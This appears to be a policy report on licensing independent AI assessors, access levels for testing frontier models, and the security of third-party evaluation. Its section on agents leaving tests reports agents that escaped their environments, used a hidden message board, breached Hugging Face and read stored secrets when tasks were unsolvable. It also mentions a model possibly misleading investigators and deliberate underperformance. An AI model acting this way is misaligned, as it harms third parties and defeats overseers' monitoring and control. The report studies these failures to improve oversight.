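The bill would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, to publish a report on each new model and to report serious incidents. A developer counts as "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. The auditor would need relevant expertise but would not need a licence.

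Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models that the developer uses only internally. This is much harder than checking that a company followed its own rules, because the rules themselves may be weak.

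Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out two gaps in its coverage. The IVO requirement applies only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a company could spend far more than $10 billion on research and escape it because it had not yet sold anything. The Under Secretary could also raise the computation threshold but not lower it, even if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less computation. King would apply the requirement to developers that exceed either the revenue or the spending threshold, allow the computation threshold to be lowered as well as raised, and add benchmark scores as another trigger. These changes seem worthwhile, since the companies most likely to escape the requirement are new ones with little public record.

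An applicant would submit a plan covering its proposed benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them, how it would keep its methods up to date, any subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone involved. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, but applicants could choose how to meet them. The bill therefore leans towards competing methods, which make results from different assessors harder to compare.

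Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One such kind is a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

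An accredited laboratory has to show only that it can measure something reliably, whereas an IVO would have to weigh expected benefits against rare disasters, for which there is no accepted method of measurement. The bill's licensing clauses also do not include a proficiency test, though the Under Secretary could probably add one by regulation. As the bill is written, an applicant with a persuasive plan and well-qualified staff could obtain a licence without ever showing that it can elicit a model's abilities.

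An IVO would lose its licence if its plan proved materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, if technology made its methods obsolete, or if it broke its other obligations under the Act. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the model failed because the developer did not make that correction.

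That exception is fair, but it gives IVOs a reason to recommend every correction they can think of, so they can later show they warned the developer. Much of the pressure on IVOs to do their job properly would also have to come from the threat of losing their licence, because the bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

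The Under Secretary would set procedures for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, which would advise on granting and revoking licences. An IVO could also hire specialists for parts of an assessment, which is useful because few organisations are expert in biology, hacking and corporate governance at once. These specialists would have the same duties as the IVO, which would remain responsible for the whole report. A lead partner would sign each report and certify that it was accurate and that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. This role corresponds to that of the named person at the end of the laboratory chain.

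IVOs would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. If a different IVO carried it out, the extra assessment could serve as a limited form of proficiency testing on real models.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day and no later action as of early September. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But in mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no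 vote on AI regulation was expected soon. Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### What the states have done

States have moved faster, though mostly with requirements that take effect later. California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, which must cover lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. The second, *AB 1405*, creates a public register of AI auditors, where people can also report misconduct, according to its official digest (CalMatters, 2026). From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts the audits it covers must first register.

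Registration is weaker than accreditation because it identifies auditors and the rules that bind them but doesn't show that they are competent. SB 813's designation comes closer to accreditation, but developers don't have to use a designated IVO. An earlier version of the bill gave them a reason to do so because, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case. This reduces the damage a careless certificate could do, but it also removes much of the incentive to seek one.

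Illinois took the opposite course with SB 315, which requires audits but creates no system for approving auditors. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. The developer chooses the auditor, who must meet conditions on expertise and independence. According to the law firm Cooley, the auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards. Such standards barely exist for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have to interpret much of what the law requires themselves. DLA Piper also notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports, which would make poor audits harder to detect.

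New York's proposal combines the two approaches. The Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) and an identical Assembly bill, *A. 11636* (2026), would require yearly verification from the start but at first let developers choose any verifier with no financial tie to them. Once the state had written its accreditation rules, developers could hire only accredited verifiers. This would give the state some experience of real audits before it had to decide what makes a good one.

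Virginia's bill originally provided for a state agency to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The enacted version, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, instead directs a legislative commission to study whether such a system is feasible. A budget amendment, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), provided $25,000 for the study.

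| Law or bill | Who approves assessors | What they assess | Mandatory for developers? | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | Risks of an AI system or model | No | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 (law) | The same agency registers auditors but does not test their skill | AI audits that the law covers | No, but auditors must register | 1 January 2029 |
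| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Nobody; the developer chooses within legal conditions | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, and internal controls | Yes, yearly, for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2028 |
| Virginia SB 384, Chapter 426 (law) | Nobody | Nothing yet; a commission studies the idea | No | Study due 1 November 2026 |
| New York S10373/A11636 (bill) | A state office would accredit verifiers | Compliance with the developer's own framework, its redactions and its public statements | Yes, yearly, for large frontier developers | Soon after enactment; accredited verifiers only from 1 January 2029 |

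The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning third-party audits and verification for catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The summary lists Illinois's SB 315 as an example of the laws this clause targets. California's SB 813 may be less exposed because it imposes no duty on developers. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

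### How much assurance an assessor can give

Accreditation shows that an assessor is competent, but a competent assessor may still have had only two weeks and a few documents. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which are meant to show readers of a report how thorough the particular assessment was.

A level 1 audit covers one system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions, switch some safety filters on and off, run private tests and interview key staff, but relies on the company's written statements for much of the other information. A level 2 audit takes months at least and also covers company practices. The auditor sees samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use and information about past incidents. With this access, the auditor can rerun some of the company's own tests, look for deliberate underperformance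 by the model, and check that the audited model is the one customers use.

A level 3 audit would last several years, with full access to all the company's models and the authority to examine any area of concern. Level 4 would add continuous verification strong enough to detect active deception, which Brundage and colleagues compare to checking compliance with a treaty. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets.

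The higher audit levels are meant to rule out findings that are correct about one part of a company but misleading about the whole. For example, an auditor might approve safeguards that the company changes a week later. Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch honest errors but are less likely to catch fraud.

As with Common Criteria, a high level means the auditor is confident in the conclusion, even if the conclusion is that the safeguards are very poor. Accreditation could use the same scale. Brundage and colleagues call for tiered certifications and endorsements for particular specialities, so an assessor might be approved only for level 1 work on cyberattacks.

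The levels also make it easier to see how much a law requires. Illinois's yearly compliance check could probably fit within level 1 or 2. The FRONTIER Act's IVO would assess the whole company continuously, with access to all the information reasonably necessary. This is closer to level 3, which Brundage and colleagues considered not yet feasible, so the first IVOs would probably deliver less than the bill describes. Their reports should state the level they reached.

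### Whether certification is premature

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal's account of the hearing, its representative, Laura Bennett, argued that AI auditing had no objective standards for judging auditors' quality, and that a register without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition replied that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

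Financial auditing is an imperfect model for AI assessment because auditors have detailed accounting rules and long experience of what fraud looks like, while AI assessors are still working out their tools. METR found this when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the work took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 of computing credits. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages between about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said that the field was using "unproven and currently flawed tools" to make up for a severe shortage of human time.

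King responds to worries about immature science by arguing that the FRONTIER Act keeps technical standards out of the statute, so IVOs could change their methods as the science improves and would compete to build a good record. This answers the concern that Congress would freeze a bad standard into law, but it does not help an official who must decide this year whether an applicant's methods are good enough.

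Accrediting an assessor does not require anyone to certify that a model is safe. A laboratory can measure lead in water accurately while scientists still disagree about how much lead is harmful. Likewise, an accreditation body can check whether an assessor's results on hacking tasks are close to the reference value, even if nobody can say what score would make a model safe to release. SB 813 partly follows this logic by requiring the agency to state publicly that its criteria do not recommend or endorse any AI system.

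The objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, because the Under Secretary must find that a plan is adequate to *ensure* acceptable mitigation. If the science cannot support that finding, the Under Secretary would have to either license nobody or license applicants on evidence that does not meet the legal standard. Congress could avoid this by requiring applicants to show that they can detect inadequate mitigation, which is closer to what a competent assessor can do.

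Delaying accreditation also carries a risk, because developers will choose their own auditors in the meantime. Illinois's audits begin in 2028 whether or not anyone has set standards for auditors, and six leading companies have already pledged to hire auditors by the end of 2026. It would make sense to start with narrow scopes where tasks have clear answers, such as automated hacking tests, and add others as proficiency tests become available. Companies may advertise a narrow test as proof of general safety, so each report would need to state its scope prominently. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations, and that California's laws were a small step towards one.

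### Whether the licensing office could cope

The FRONTIER Act creates the post of Under Secretary in its list of definitions and authorises no money for the office. The only fees it provides for cover the cost of registering large developers. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue rules on safety frameworks and on licensing IVOs, as well as criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to matter. The office would then have to judge applicants' plans, review incident reports and settle disputes over redactions. By comparison, King notes that an earlier draft of the legislation would have given the American testing centre a role in the IVO system and authorised $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029.

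Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on the work, so the duty would never begin if a weak office licensed no one. An overworked office might instead approve doubtful applicants to get the system started, and would then have few staff to catch its mistakes.

Supporters can reply that licensing is meant to reduce the government's workload, because private specialists would do the assessments. King would have the Commerce Department set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Probably only a handful of companies would meet the "very large" thresholds, so the office might need to supervise only a few IVOs. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in the testing centre, which could supply methods while other officials handled licences and enforcement.

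Relying on accredited outside assessors reduces the number of staff the office needs more than the expertise it needs. Someone in government must still recognise a testing plan that sounds rigorous but would miss a dangerous ability in a model, and people who can do that are scarce and expensive. Expert panels could help, although many of the best-informed candidates will have worked for the developers.

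The office could also use NIST's accreditation programme, which already inspects laboratories for a fee, to do the routine checks of records, staff and security. California will likewise charge registered auditors an annual fee under AB 1405. The testing centre could prepare reference models, and applicants could pay to be tested on them. This would give the Under Secretary test results to consider alongside each plan, but Congress would still need to fund the reference models before the first applicants arrived.

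## Testing in many places: access to models and its security risks

An approved assessor still needs access to a model to test it, but developers have good reason not to hand over a copy. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back. Assessors seldom need a copy, because they can send their tests to a model that stays on a computer someone else secures.

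### How an assessor works without a copy

In remote testing, the assessor queries the model through an API. Testing an agent takes many such exchanges. The model outputs a command, the assessor's test environment runs it and returns the result, and the model outputs the next command. The model's weights and the machines on which the agent acts can be in different buildings and belong to different organisations.

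Testing the ordinary version of a model shows how it behaves for customers, but its safeguards hide part of its ability. To let assessors test for dangerous capabilities, the developer can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, or offer a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues class all of this as "black-box" access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), because the assessor still sees only text. If the text includes the model's written reasoning, the assessor can more easily tell whether the model couldn't do a task or declined to. But assessors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on how skilled they are at drawing out the model's abilities.

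An API can also provide more than text. "Grey-box" access might include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each word fragment, or fine-tuning, in which the model is trained further on the developer's servers with data the assessor supplies. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. "White-box" access adds all of the model's internal signals, which can reveal behaviour that prompts miss. Deeper access also exposes more about how the model is built. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier research that used log-probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's architecture.

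An assessor working on the developer's premises can read internal reports and examine the model without sending anything sensitive over the internet. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred this arrangement but considered it unfeasible for now, because governments might treat foreign inspectors as spies and no international body had the authority to send them. These objections matter less when the assessor and the developer are in the same country. Even then, the developer can see which tests the assessor runs, because it owns the building, the machines and the logs.

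If the developer delivers a model's weights to a secure government site, officials can run secret tasks without showing them to the company, but they must then guard a second copy of the weights. If officials query the developer's servers instead, the weights stay with the developer, but officials have to send it the tasks. The American voluntary framework allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*. Executive Order 14409 requires safeguards against cyberattacks, insider threats and theft of intellectual property during that period. The White House has not released the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weights would leave the developer's servers.

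Protected computing is meant to let an assessor test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the held-out test items to the developer. It uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The developer encrypts the weights and the assessor encrypts the test. Before either releases a key, both check a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the program the enclave will run. The program then applies the test to the model and releases only the results that both sides approved in advance. A digital fingerprint of the model can also show whether the developer substituted a safer version.

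In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical way to keep inputs private, but they were unsure whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. They thought homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, was far from ready for large language models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still found that such tools needed to become more efficient and less burdensome before companies could rely on them at scale. Even a perfect enclave would suit a fixed test better than an investigation, because an assessor who noticed something odd could not follow it up until both sides had approved another program.

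| Arrangement | What enters | What leaves | Who controls the logs | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries, ordinary version | Prompts | Answers | The developer, unless it agrees to keep none; the assessor has its own record | How does the model behave for customers, and do its safeguards hold? |
| Remote queries, safeguards removed | Prompts, sometimes training data | Answers, sometimes reasoning and log-probabilities | As above | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? |
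| Developer's premises | The assessor's staff and tests | Notes and results that the developer clears | The developer | Do internal records support the company's claims? What happens inside the model? |
| Secure government site | Secret tasks, and either the weights or a protected connection | Conclusions that officials clear | The government, though a developer that hosts the model also sees queries | Can the model help with threats whose details are secret? |
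| Protected computing | Encrypted weights and an approved test | Results that both sides approved in advance | Neither side alone, if the enclave signs the record | What does this exact model score on this fixed test? |

These arrangements can be combined. In the network example, an assessor could run the common core of tasks in an enclave, where the score would be hard to dispute, and then spend two weeks trying to beat that score through an unfiltered API.

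### Three access levels and Europe's "appropriate" access

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is unusually specific about what outside assessors should receive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

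Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to testing them internally. A company may skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. The second is when the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A shortage of evaluators could therefore excuse companies from outside testing just when many new models need it.

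Evaluators should get adequate computing power, staff support and information, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and past test results. Where appropriate, they should also get access to the model's internal signals, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most risks and methods. The Code does not specify which models need the deeper access.

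Charnock and colleagues try to fill that gap. They note that the Code recognises three standards of "appropriate" practice (best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods), and they propose an access level for each.

Access Level 1 (AL1) combines black-box access with limited information. The assessor can query helpful-only versions and snapshots from training, read the model's reasoning, and switch filters on and off. The company also describes its safeguards and makes basic statements about its own test results. This might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

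At AL2, the assessor can also fine-tune the model, see log-probabilities and learn in detail how the company ran its own evaluations. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level for models with significantly greater abilities. They think companies could provide it now, because secure interfaces and contracts can control most of the added risk.

AL3 adds the model's full internal signals, direct access to its filters, a breakdown of the training data and complete internal test reports. It might suit a model whose release depends on the test results. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) by January 2026.

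Unlike the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, an access level describes only what the assessor received, so a careless assessor could have AL3 access and still deserve little confidence.

Each access level combines access to the model, information about it, and time, and more of one does not always make up for less of another. Complete documentation will not reveal a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) if the developer doesn't know it is there, and an assessor cannot do much with internal signals in three days. But a company that cannot spare more time can instead provide log-probabilities, which let the assessor reach the same precision with fewer runs.

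All three levels include at least 20 business days of testing. By that measure, many outside assessments have fallen short of AL1.

### What assessors have received

Outside evaluators had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about a week in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they can rarely build new tests or repeat failed ones.

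The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, collected information on eight companies' models from the same year, partly by surveying the companies. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok-4. The institute found no mention of outside testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

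The xAI figure conflicts with Charnock and colleagues' view that no frontier company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. xAI reported the figure itself in a survey response that did not name the evaluators, so it is hard to check. The reported figures are also maximums, and other evaluators of the same model may have had far less time. Access had not clearly lengthened a year later, when METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half the period in the Code's example.

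The depth of access varied less than the time allowed for testing. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai said they had provided helpful-only or base models, and Google DeepMind provided its model with the safety filters turned off. All of these count as black-box access. Government testers sometimes received more. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards, and details such as known weaknesses and filter scores. Under a distributed system, private assessors would need similar material to do the same work.

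The conditions attached to access could matter as much as its length. Google DeepMind let outside testers choose their methods, but its own experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. OpenAI had the final say over what its system card included, though evaluators could publish independent tests of the released model without its approval. OpenAI finished outside safety testing of GPT-5 only after deploying the model widely within the company, while xAI said it finished its outside tests before internal deployment. An assessor who arrives after internal deployment can still inform the decision to release a model, but is too late to prevent harm from its use inside the company.

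### Mapping the security risks

Developers often cite security when they limit access. A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank on defence and security, tried to identify which kinds of access create which risks. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three online workshops between October and December 2025 and on individual consultations. The 39 experts who took part included evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. The report covers private assessors and independent researchers testing closed models, and leaves out government regulators.

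The taskforce identified seven categories of risk. Model theft includes copying the weights and training an imitation on the model's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the developer's methods to build something similar. In model manipulation, an attacker changes the model, for example by planting a backdoor. In a safety bypass, the attacker gets past the model's safeguards without changing it. The other three categories are accidental exposure of sensitive material, stolen credentials, and access that lingers after the assessor's work has ended. Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of the model to cause real harm, as a possible result of these risks and rate it separately.

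They rated a risk as high if a type of access was a main route to it, medium if the access made it meaningfully easier, and low if the access contributed indirectly. They count six types of access in their summary and seven in the main text, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation results.

| Type of access | Risks rated high | Risks rated medium |
|---|---|---|
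| Querying the model | Safety bypass | Theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials, lingering access |
| Reading its internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponisation, stolen credentials |
| Changing its internals | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, lingering access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | None | Safety bypass, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access |
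| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, stolen credentials |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, stolen credentials |
| Tools and test environment | Lingering access | Safety bypass |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure |

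The ability to change a model's internals carries the most serious risks. Querying a model and seeing its evaluation results carry the lowest overall risk, though neither is harmless. Stolen credentials and lingering access make other attacks easier at almost every level, but ordinary security measures can reduce both.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the examples come from outside model testing. Hurel and colleagues list stolen credentials among the risks of access to tools and test environments, which can include login tokens, but their matrix has no rating for that combination. Google supported the project and has a commercial interest in how much access assessors get. However, Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and for wider access under suitable protections, so the paper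 does not simply favour developers.

Hurel and colleagues also depart from the access levels they borrow from Charnock and colleagues. They place a model's raw reasoning and system prompt at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both at AL1. A contract that promised "AL1 access" might or might not cover them, so an authority would do better to list the items it requires.

### Controls, and who keeps the logs

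Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. To prevent theft, a developer can keep the weights in an enclave that allows no exports. Hardware security keys and multi-factor login make stolen passwords less useful, and automatic expiry prevents access from lasting longer than needed. Contracts can require assessors to pass a security check before they start and to report breaches. Assessors who discover a dangerous capability would have to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours.

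Some of these measures conflict with the need to keep test items secret. To detect theft, the developer would log sessions and look for suspicious patterns in an assessor's queries, but reading the queries would also reveal the held-out items. Under the EU's Code, companies may not store or analyse an evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they kept no such records, and Anthropic gave evaluators access with zero data retention. Not keeping records protects the tests but makes it harder for the developer to notice a thief or a misbehaving agent.

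An authority could resolve this by having the assessor, or a separate custodian, keep complete logs. Automated monitoring would alert the developer to signs of an attack without revealing the tasks, and investigators could open the relevant logs after an incident. Somebody would still have to watch the alerts during the test, because otherwise the logs would mostly help to explain damage that had already happened.

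The division of responsibility is another weak point. Hurel and colleagues make developers solely responsible for every technical control, split most other duties between developers and assessors, and assign no control to assessors alone. Yet an assessor often builds the environment in which an agent acts, and the developer may know little about how it works.

### Leaks through outside parties

In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved external researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. This is the closest precedent for a model leaking through outside testers. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Approving the researchers did little to prevent a leak once they had copies, which is a strong argument for letting assessors use a model without giving them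 its weights.

Two other cases involved suppliers that were not testing models. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that an Anthropic contractor had left a folder open to the public. The folder contained guidance on which websites workers should use when helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. Business Insider found no evidence of malicious use. The following month, Google's threat researchers reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from an AI chatbot provider and used them to take large amounts of customer data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their systems.

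These cases show that an outsider's routine mistakes can expose a developer, and that small suppliers can provide a way into much larger companies. None shows an assessor deliberately stealing a frontier model. Tlaie and Farrell classify threats by the attacker's resources and by how much deliberate intent each threat requires. The threats range from a government espionage programme to an access key that someone publishes by accident.

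### When agents left the test

The RUSI taskforce focused on risks that people cause, deliberately or by mistake, and mostly set aside models' own misbehaviour. Two months after it published its report, the most serious known failures involved agents that left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI had warnings before the agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were communicating through an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the security team repaired the affected service and let testing resume. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and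 the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of that response did not know how significant the message board was. The agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also reached OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI already had a system to monitor models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The choice of tasks also contributed. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. Agents that could not succeed by legitimate means kept looking for other means. A public method could require assessors to identify possibly unsolvable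 tasks and let the model stop without penalty.

OpenAI paused some training and isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires monitoring of reasoning in every evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It has set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the default was to continue testing unless someone saw sufficient reason to stop it.

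Anthropic's cases are more directly relevant to outside assessors. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. All three involved a test environment from the security company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had checked every connection beforehand or monitored the logs closely enough during the tests.

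Anthropic found these incidents in late July, though the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. The first review also missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering evidence that METR had requested, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. METR's request therefore led the company to discover a gap in its own search before METR had delivered its findings.

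OpenAI, another Irregular customer, reported that a misconfigured Irregular environment had also let its models reach the public internet. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, created a tag for accidental cyberattacks to keep track of the cases.

On 4 August, the British government's AI Security Institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had internet access by design. Checking for open connections would therefore not have been enough. The testers also needed limits on what the model could do online and a way to stop it quickly.

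Anthropic said it would monitor evaluations continuously and check its suppliers' environments more rigorously. Kelly's *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs* reports that it also published security rules for organisations that test its models. Such rules are reasonable after these failures, but they give developers another way to exclude assessors they dislike. If every developer writes its own rules, assessors will also have to meet several sets of requirements. An authority could avoid both problems by making one set of security rules a condition of accreditation.

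Leaving the safeguards on can reduce these risks. OpenAI found that using the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this evaluation. But a test of the model's full ability has to run without those safeguards, so the test environment must contain the model without relying on it to behave safely.

### One site or several

Testing at several sites gives attackers more targets. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and breaches occur independently. The chance of at least one breach among *n* sites that year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 9.6% for five sites.

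Spreading models across several sites limits the damage from a breach only if the sites don't duplicate the weights. If one site held the weights of five models, the expected loss would be 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 models a year. If each of five sites held a different model, the expected loss would be the same, but breaches would be more frequent and smaller. If all five sites held copies of all five models, a breach at any of them could expose everything, and the yearly chance of losing the whole collection would rise from 2% to 9.6%.

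In practice, some sites would be more secure than others. A single government site could have guards, isolated networks and specialists that a small assessor could not afford. It would also be a much more valuable target, because it would hold every leading developer's newest model. A foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to get in, and one disloyal employee could do enormous damage. Developers might well refuse to send their weights there.

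A single site can also stop working. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs that models had reached the internet. If a single national testing site had to do the same, every model due for testing would be delayed or go untested. With several sites, the others could continue testing, provided they did not share the fault.

The sites might share a weakness, however. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported, and that partner's environments also affected OpenAI. If five sites used one supplier's software, the same mistake could cause breaches at all of them at once, and the 9.6% calculation would no longer apply.

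It is probably best to store the weights away from the places where assessors work. The weights would stay on the developer's servers or, for tests that require secret tasks, at a very small number of government sites. Most assessors would connect remotely, with the access their test requires. Only a few could change a model's internals, and they would do so on machines they could not copy from.

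This would reduce the risk of theft but would not contain an agent. An agent can harm other organisations from an assessor's test environment even if the environment holds no weights, because the agent's commands run there. Accreditation should therefore cover the site as well as the staff. Before each hacking test, someone who did not build the environment should check its connections to the outside world. Someone should also watch the run live, with authority to stop it without asking the developer or the assessor's management.

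## Restricted threat information and the classified benchmark in the United States

A secure site protects the model, but the authority also has to protect parts of the test, so it keeps them in a restricted annex that only authorised people may read. The American government keeps more of its own programme secret. In June 2026 it ordered a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and officials have since withheld nearly all the surrounding rules from the public, including a framework that one official described as unclassified.

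### What belongs in an annex

An annex may hold information about adversaries, hazardous technical detail, test items and exact thresholds.

Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a criminal group can break into company networks but usually gets caught before it reaches anything valuable. Testers could conclude that a model good at avoiding detection would make the group much more dangerous. But if the group read the same information, it would learn what the agency knows, and perhaps who informed on it. Intelligence officers deal with this by writing a "tear line" version of a report, which keeps the conclusion, omits the source, and is usually enough for testers.

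Hazardous technical detail includes unpatched flaws in widely used software and the steps at which untrained people fail when they try to grow a pathogen. Solutions, grading rubrics and logs of earlier runs need the same protection as the test items they accompany. Exact thresholds belong in the annex so that developers cannot aim just below them.

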